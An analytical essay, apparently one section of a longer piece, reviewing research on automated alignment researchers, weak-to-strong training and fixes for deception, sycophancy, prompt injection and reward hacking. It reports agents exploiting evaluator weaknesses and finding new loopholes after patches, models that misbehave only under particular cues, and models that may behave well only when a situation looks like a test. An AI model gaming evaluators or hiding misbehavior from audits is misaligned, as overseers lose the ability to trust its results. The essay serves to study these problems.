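People train today's AI assistants partly by judging their answers, which will get harder if the assistants start doing work that people can't check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the person. Their procedure, developed at OpenAI, works as follows:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers. It will still make many mistakes.
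2. Have the teacher label new examples.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score from step 4. Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chat replies 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.23. One that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

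A student can beat its teacher because a large model may already have learned what a good reply looks like from its original training text, so the labels only have to draw this out. But the student may also copy the teacher's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels on language tasks. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

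Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagrees. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When they checked why this helped, they found that the student was copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes. People designed all of their methods, and none worked in every setting, so a method that fails to transfer did not necessarily come from automated search.

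### Nine agents and two people

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the new experiment, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The teacher and student were small public Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. The main task was to choose the better of two chat replies.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each had its own workspace, but they shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. A separate server held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each set of predictions. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets, but no procedure to follow. For comparison, two of the researchers had spent a week on the same task.

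| | Researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 9 |
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, or 800 hours across all the agents |
| Work | Tuned four methods from earlier papers | Invented and tested their own methods, with the researchers' code available |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents' work cost about $18,000, including the computing.

These conditions are too different for a fair comparison. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and these two were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. *takes on automating alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but much of the reason for automating the work is to run that many experiments.

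The 0.97 is also probably too high, for the same reason as the best scores in the search for fairer networks. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data in effect became validation data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97, but it means the 0.97 was not measured on held-out data.

Some agents also raised their scores by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluator, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. The researchers had predicted none of the exploits, and when they patched the evaluation, the agents found new ones. The patches fixed only symptoms, since the agents still had the same incentive to look for loopholes.

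### Trying the methods on other tasks

The researchers applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat task to two other tasks: judging whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and judging whether code is correct. They could adjust the hyperparameters but not the methods.

The best method worked on both datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was half the maths score but still about twice the best result from the methods the researchers had tuned. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

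Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the judgments the student makes before any training, which are much less accurate on code than on maths. This is plausible, and they measured the difference in accuracy, but they don't report an experiment that isolates its effect. They could corrupt the student's maths judgments until they were as inaccurate as its judgments of code. If the method then failed on maths too, the explanation would be much stronger.

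They also found that a held-out test can differ from the original and still fail to expose methods that exploit patterns in the data. Each task had a second test set, drawn from a different source or from harder problems. On maths and code, some of these methods passed the second test too, presumably because both sets contained the same patterns. The corner marks in the hospital example would cause the same problem if the third hospital used the same portable machine as the first.

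### What happened at production scale

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains disappeared when Anthropic applied the winning method to its production model. Wen and colleagues confirm that a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's production training system showed no clear benefit. The best configuration improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise.

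However, they identify the method as one that scored 0.78 on the chat task, not 0.97. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, which may be where The Decoder got the idea. If the technical account is right, nobody has reported how the winning method performs in production.

The method that they did try corrects the teacher's labels before training the student. It first asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, wording the question in several ways and presenting the replies in both orders. The student's margin is how much more probability it gives to one answer than to the other. The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, and combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule. In simplified form, if the teacher picks reply A, the probability that A really is better is

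$$P(A) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

where $p$ is the student's own probability for A and $q$ is the teacher's accuracy on examples of that kind. After training on the corrected labels, the student gives its opinion again, and the method repeats the correction.

Suppose the teacher picks A and is right 70% of the time. If the student gives A only a 20% chance, the formula gives 37%, and the corrected label favours B. If the student instead gives A a 48% chance, the result is 68%, almost the same as the teacher's 70%. A student with weak margins therefore can't correct much, and ends up learning from nearly the same labels it was supposed to improve.

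According to Wen and colleagues, the method fell short because Sonnet's margins on the production comparisons were too weak to correct the labels usefully. They could see this because they understood the method well enough to check an intermediate step. If the agents had returned only a program and a score, the researchers would have had little idea from the half-point gain where to look. This is another exception to premise 2, at least for agents whose methods people can still follow.

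### Why were the margins weak?

The method failed because the margins were weak, and Wen and colleagues suspect the margins were weak because they asked the question badly, which they call "an elicitation failure on our part". They had made the model choose between A and B in a single token (a word or part of a word) without letting it reason first, and they used only one way of scoring the replies. They don't report trying the alternatives.

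An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to their suspicion. Its method looks for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, rather than judging each example separately. This makes the model more likely to apply one consistent idea of what "better" means. On three public benchmarks, judging examples one at a time was often no better than guessing, even with a carefully written prompt. On two of the three, training on the method's labels worked as well as training on the correct ones.

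They also used this method with the base version of Claude Sonnet 4 to label 5,000 comparisons, then trained an assistant on those labels. On average, it did as well as one trained on production-quality human labels, although it was weaker on maths and code. So the base model did have usable preferences about helpfulness, and a different way of asking elicited them. But the method was different and used no weak teacher, and the comparisons may not have been the same, so the result doesn't show that better questions would have made the April trial succeed.

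The same paper also includes a case where better questions won't help. Wen, Ankner and colleagues made a set of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance because the model had no way of knowing about this preference. If the production labels reflected standards that Sonnet didn't associate with helpfulness, its margins might have been weak however the researchers asked. The margins might also have been weak because the replies in each pair were close in quality.

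Another possibility is that production data contains more distractions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods on data meant to be more realistic than the usual benchmarks. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The researchers didn't test weak-to-strong methods, but here too people had designed the methods that failed.

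### Experiments that could find the cause

The production trial changed the student, the data and the training system at the same time, so its result can't show which of them mattered. Two more runs would help separate the first two:

| Student | Public chat data | Production data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | PGR of 0.78 | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4 | Not reported | No clear gain |

If the method worked with Sonnet on the public data, the production data would be the likely problem. If it worked with Qwen on the production data, the likely problem would be the change of model or training system. If both new runs failed, that would suggest the method needs the original combination of model and data.

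To test the suspected cause directly, the researchers could keep Sonnet and the production data and change only how they ask for its preferences, for example by letting it reason before it answers. Multiplying the margins by ten wouldn't be a fair test, because it would enlarge the margins of wrong preferences along with those of right ones. They could then do the reverse with Qwen, adding noise to its margins until they were as uninformative as Sonnet's. If the method started working in the first experiment and stopped working in the second, that would show that uninformative margins were a cause of the failure. The researchers would still need to try the new way of asking on a third model or dataset to see whether it prevents similar failures.

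None of this would show whether the automated search caused the lack of improvement. To test that, the researchers should also run the four hand-tuned methods on Sonnet with the same data. If those methods gained nothing either, the trial would provide little evidence about automated design in particular.

### What the failure means for the argument

Premise 4 predicts that some methods will win on the evaluator and then fail elsewhere. Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on. The agents ran many ablations, which removed most of the parts that contributed nothing. But an ablation on Qwen and one chat dataset can only show that a part helps there. If the student made confident predictions of its own in every run, the ablations can't show that the part depends on them.

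The researchers' response fits premise 3 much less well. They tested whether the methods transferred, published the failure in the same post as the 0.97 result, and traced the failure back one step. But as with DARTS, this was research rather than an attempt to fix a failing product, and they stopped before finding out why the margins were weak.

Their main recommendation is to let agents test ideas on several domains and datasets during the search, then check the results on entirely new ones. This is repeated search with a broader evaluation, like testing at twenty hospitals in the X-ray example, so it might work without anyone learning why this method didn't transfer.

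That could be a serious gap for weak-to-strong training, which is meant for situations in which people can't tell which answers are correct. Without correct answers, nobody can calculate a PGR. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail unnoticed until the consequences were catastrophic. Burns and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that trusting such methods would require knowing when and why they work.

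Wen and colleagues find the agents' methods understandable for now, and say checking them takes far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. In a later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents optimized several safety benchmarks at once and wrote a readable account of each method before seeing its score.

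## Automated researchers that reduce alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study that broadened the evaluation much as Wen and colleagues had recommended. For each of ten kinds of misbehavior, agents looked for a training method that improved several benchmarks at once. In all ten cases, the best method they found also helped on a test the agents had never seen. This is the strongest recent evidence that developers can put safety objectives into a search.

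The study first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* now makes narrower claims. Its current title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, meaning those that public benchmarks already measure. The first version said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The revised version mentions only "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which people also have to choose and can get wrong.

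### How the agents search

Each kind of misbehavior had its own team of agents and a small public model that showed it. The models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. A search works as follows:

1. Four agents survey the literature. One of them covers why the failure arises and how researchers measure it.
2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each picks a method to try.
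3. The agent writes a short paper describing the method, the training data and the reasons it should work. It can't change the paper once it has seen the result.
4. Monitoring programs read the code. They reject a method that differs from its paper, uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model.
5. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores it.
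6. The agent posts its result and code for the others to read, then starts again. The search stops after 48 hours, or earlier if progress stalls.

The fourth step guards against a problem in ARTS, where the model that wrote the code sometimes replaced the hypothesis it was supposed to test. A developer who reads one of these papers can be more confident that it describes the program that produced the score.

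The score on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closes. It is calculated like PGR, with the original model in place of the teacher and a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents try to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, which for $n$ benchmarks is the $n$th root of their product. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If the third benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

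### What they achieved

The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed for each failure. The researchers later tried a leading method on a larger model, and the last column compares that model's size with the size of the model used in the search.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
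| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
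| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on that benchmark. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the selected methods to larger models, including some from a different developer. They moved the method for reducing power-seeking, for example, from a Llama model to a Phi model.

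The researchers then used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke misbehavior and another judges the replies. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles and scored the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods improved on the original model for almost every combination of failure and conversation length (one, three or five turns).

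All ten methods also lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The reward hacking method, which had the highest safety score, also lost 10 points on school maths problems. These methods passed the capability check because it rejected a method only if its confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 test questions, that requires a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Anthropic states in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but can't certify that capability is unchanged, and in their revised abstract they describe the methods as "largely preserving" it.

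In two further searches, teams of twelve agents spent a week improving ten safety measures at once, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues expected agents to make the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so they rejected any model that did this measurably more than the original. On the 32-billion model, the best method that passed this check scored 21.6, and the best that failed scored 48.0. Without the check, the search would have returned a model that looked much safer but was less useful.

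The last experiment was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the full alignment training, closed 72%.

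Unlike in the weak-to-strong study, the agent searched on the production-grade model itself, so its method didn't need to transfer. But the 65% is a score on Petri, which the agent had also tuned its data against. Anthropic's own training covers much more than ten failures, so the small number of examples doesn't mean the rest of that training is unnecessary.

### Comparison with human researchers

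Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, under the same rules. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and they submitted 30 ideas in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the capability check improved the score.

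The difference was most striking for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, but the two figures measure different things. The 85% is an average over several searches that each kept the best of many attempts, while the 20% is the average of six human proposals, good and bad. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that proposal closed about 68% of the gap.

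The people also had no chance to run an experiment and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, and that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result. They add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers. They think the results support having people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

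Cost is an argument for that arrangement. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 before computing time. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200.

A separate experiment tested whether human ideas would help the agents. Thirty searches that each began from a human proposal did about as well as thirty that began from the agents' own choice. In another test, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. Human insight may therefore have added little here, although all the agents had read a survey of methods that people invented. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published approach.

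### One method, from failure to fix

The winning method for deception shows what the agents contributed. It targeted a failure in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Such a model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but change its answer if the user offers a $200 tip to hear something else or asks it to continue a document in which the capital is Sydney.

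The agent's explanation was that the model knows the fact, but the surrounding text changes what it reports. The simplest remedy would train the model to ignore such text. However, a request to answer in capital letters is also extra text, and a model trained to ignore it would become worse at following instructions. The agent dealt with this by combining several kinds of training example:

- A question with pressure added, followed by the answer the model gives without pressure.
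- A passage containing a false fact, followed by a short correction and the model's own answer.
- The same passage with the true fact, which the model continues without correcting anything.
- A request for a particular format, followed by an answer that obeys it.
- Ordinary questions and instructions, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

The second and third kinds form matched pairs that differ only in whether the planted fact is true. A model that corrected every passage would get the true ones wrong, so it has to distinguish true statements from false ones. The false facts came from fixed lists, such as lists of capitals and chemical symbols, and Gemma itself generated all the target answers. The agent made between 2,000 and 2,600 examples and trained only the attention layers, reasoning that this would leave stored facts unchanged.

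Like the agent's method, the best human proposal for reducing deception trained the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gave without pressure, but it concentrated on prompts where the model had given in. The agent's method was therefore easy enough for a person to follow, and someone had already thought of most of it.

### Whether the study explains the misbehavior

The agent's account of deception is plausible, but its paper was finished before training began and so contains no results. Freezing the paper prevents the agent from inventing a reason afterwards, but it doesn't establish that the original account is right. For example, Chen and colleagues don't report what happens without the matched pairs, so it is unclear whether the model learned to respond to truth or whether the other examples produced most of the effect.

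The human proposal cites better evidence for the account, a 2025 experiment by Irpan and colleagues. (Rohin Shah, who put the original argument on record, is a co-author.) The researchers took Gemma-2-2B's internal activity on a plain prompt and inserted it while the model was processing a prompt with pressure. The model then resisted the pressure in 86% of cases, up from 49%. This intervention suggests that the model still has the right answer available and that the pressure interferes with it. The experiment doesn't show why training produced a model that gives in so easily.

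Chen and colleagues did run ablations on sycophancy, restricting what the agents could do in each search:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Standard training on public data, unchanged | 6.0% |
| Standard training on any data they made | 4.5% |
| The same, plus learning from a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

In the third search, the model could learn from finished answers and also from the probabilities that an unchanged copy of itself gave to each possible word. This addition alone accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the second and last rows. Most methods in the unrestricted search also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The winning method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the original to imitate that copy.

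These results show fairly clearly which parts of the fix mattered, although each restriction had only one run, but they show much less about the failure itself. The steering suggests that some internal direction is involved in sycophancy, since agents could use it to build a better teacher. The researchers did not trace that direction back to anything in the model's training.

The study therefore doesn't identify root causes as defined here, partly because of practical limits. An agent with a finished model and 30 minutes of training per attempt can change how the model behaves now, but it can't rerun months of earlier training with one factor removed.

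### An agent that maps the failure first

An earlier system spends more effort investigating the failure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that works in two stages, starting from a single example of bad behavior, perhaps one that an auditing tool has found.

In the first stage, the agent proposes a hypothesis about which kinds of request trigger the behavior. It writes 20 harmful requests that fit the hypothesis and 20 harmless ones that resemble them, then measures how often the model misbehaves on the harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses the harmless ones. The agent chooses each new hypothesis after seeing all the previous results, and each differs from an earlier one in at most two ways. After ten rounds, the agent has tested about 50 or 60 hypotheses.

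In the second stage, it uses 70% of these hypotheses for training and reserves some very different ones for testing. It trains the model repeatedly, adjusting the settings and the mix of harmful, harmless and ordinary requests after each attempt. The aim is to get the failure rate below 5%, lose at most one point on tests of general ability, and keep unnecessary refusals as few as possible.

Zhang and colleagues tried A3 on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that nest one trick inside another. For sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-7B, the failure rate on the reserved hypotheses fell to 5.3%, just short of the target, with 1.1% unnecessary refusals. The score on a sycophancy benchmark made by other researchers fell from 68% to 42% (lower is better), and the score on a political neutrality benchmark rose from 46% to 70% (higher is better). General ability hardly changed.

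A3 did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B, which lost its general abilities easily. With the settings that had suited Qwen, a simpler version of the training cut one knowledge score from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training, and sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the safety data to a model's general training instead of repairing the model afterwards.

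A3 forms hypotheses about how far a failure extends and tests them by changing the requests, which is part of diagnosis. In the hospital example, this would be like pasting different marks onto X-rays to find out which ones cause errors. But a list of those marks wouldn't explain how the network came to rely on them, and A3 doesn't examine the model's training. It also tests only the variations that its agent thinks of.

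### Does generalization show that a cause has gone?

If a fix works on tests that nobody used to develop it, it must have changed something more than the benchmark score. Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that this inference has some force, because some of their searches failed to generalize. One team tried to reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but −12% and 2% on two other prompt injection benchmarks. Three teams working on jailbreaks each improved results on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no average difference on the refusal benchmarks they hadn't used.

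So the unseen tests could detect a fix that only treated a symptom, and the methods developed on several benchmarks passed them. The narrow searches fit premise 4. The broader ones are more like the X-ray search with twenty hospitals, because their fixes worked elsewhere even though no one had found the cause.

The improvement may not extend far beyond what was tested, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the ones used in the search. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure. They considered lying on instruction a different problem and did not expect the fix to cover it.

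The Petri audits were more independent, and they showed uneven improvement. In three-turn conversations, the average score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the safest possible score of 1. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only about 28% of the way, even though the method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The scales measure different things, since Petri scores the worst moment of a conversation, but a developer who saw only the benchmark result would expect a much more honest model than the audits found.

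Higher benchmark scores didn't always mean better behavior. For deception, a mid-ranked method did as well in the audit as the winner. In another search, agents could use only methods that a judge considered surprising. Their best sycophancy method beat the ordinary search's winner on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, barely improving on the original model.

The tests may also miss the same problems that the agents miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that optimization makes an agent's remaining mistakes tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. They also expect AI systems that share weights, data and training to make correlated errors, so ten results that agree might be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. In the August study, versions of Claude surveyed the literature, invented the methods,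 checked the code, and conducted and judged the audits.

Chen and colleagues reply to this paper in their introduction. They accept that automated research can be dangerous when people have to judge results that are hard to check, but consider their own task safer because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. This is a good answer to the worry about persuasive but mistaken research, but a weaker one to the worry about what the benchmarks omit. A LessWrong comment about the same paper makes the point about omissions with an example from aviation. Aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required, and withholding some of the test data would not have revealed that the specification was the wrong standard for safety. Chen and colleagues concede that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

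A model might also behave well only when a situation looks like a test. In the searches on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to show awareness of an audit. But their measure relies on what the model writes, so it would miss any awareness the model didn't put into words.

A model can pass tests and misbehave elsewhere without such awareness. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many other ways. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The researchers tried three ways of preventing this, including mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations.

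Mixing insecure code with other training examples seemed to work on the usual test questions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions and told the model to put its answers into a template that looked like code, the rate rose to 25%. In a similar experiment with recipes, a model that had learned to poison only fish dishes gave no bad answers to ordinary questions about boredom or making money, but nearly 9% of its answers were bad when the question mentioned a fishing trip.

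They also took a model that already misbehaved and trained it further on good examples, which is close to what the automated researchers do. After 10,000 examples, the model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

This shows that a model can do well on unseen questions while the original behavior survives somewhere, but it doesn't show that the August methods have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues created the bad behavior themselves with a small, distinctive dataset, while the failures in Gemma and the other models presumably came from many parts of their training. The August methods also used varied examples and passed tests in unfamiliar formats.

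Researchers could narrow the possibilities by testing the repaired Gemma with forms of pressure that look nothing like its training examples. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their gains survive much more training, so researchers could also continue training the model on unrelated tasks and see whether the deception returns. If it returned quickly, the fix had probably only hidden it.

Even a fix that survived all this might leave the root cause in place. The agents start with a model that has already learned to give in to pressure. If the developer trains the next model the same way, it will probably learn the same thing and need the same repair. The repair may be enough for someone who only cares about the current model, but the developer still won't know what to change in the original training.

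### A fix based on a diagnosis

Anthropic researchers took the other approach in work published in November 2025. They linked a model's broad misalignment to its having learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward when a program marks its attempt as successful. This cheating, called reward hacking, means earning the reward without doing the task properly. In response, the researchers changed the training in which it happened.

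More recent experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) show the same pattern. Misalignment rose around the time the model learned to hack, and didn't rise in training runs where it never learned to. This comparison alone is only suggestive, because the runs where the model learned to hack might differ in some other way.

The stronger evidence comes from inoculation prompting, which tells the model in its training prompts that the hacking is acceptable. The model may still learn to hack, but it no longer learns to do so against its users' wishes. Models that hacked under these prompts had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to hack.

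A possible explanation is that learning to do one forbidden thing makes a model more like an assistant that does forbidden things in general. If hacking is allowed, it no longer implies a bad character. Whatever the mechanism, the diagnosis led Anthropic to change how it trains models. Dubiński and colleagues report that the company has used inoculation prompting in production training.

This explanation comes much closer to a root cause than anything in the August study, but it is still incomplete. If misalignment depends on how the model views hacking, then persuading it in advance that hacking is acceptable should also protect it. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this by training a model on artificial documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model expressed this belief when asked directly and maintained it in debates and under hostile questioning, but it still became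 misaligned. The belief may have been too superficial to affect what the model learned, as the title implies, or the prompts may work in some other way.

The diagnosis also didn't guarantee a complete fix. Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on three datasets of bad behavior, and the resulting models did well on the usual tests. But the inoculation prompt could bring the misbehavior back, and so could harmless prompts with a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is more like Anthropic's production training. These were small experiments, and their training still differed in kind from production training, so they can't establish how a released model would behave.

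The researchers found this weakness by testing prompts that resembled the ones used in training. They knew what the fix had changed and could make a sensible guess about where it might fail. A developer who had only a recipe and a good safety score would have had much less reason to try those prompts.
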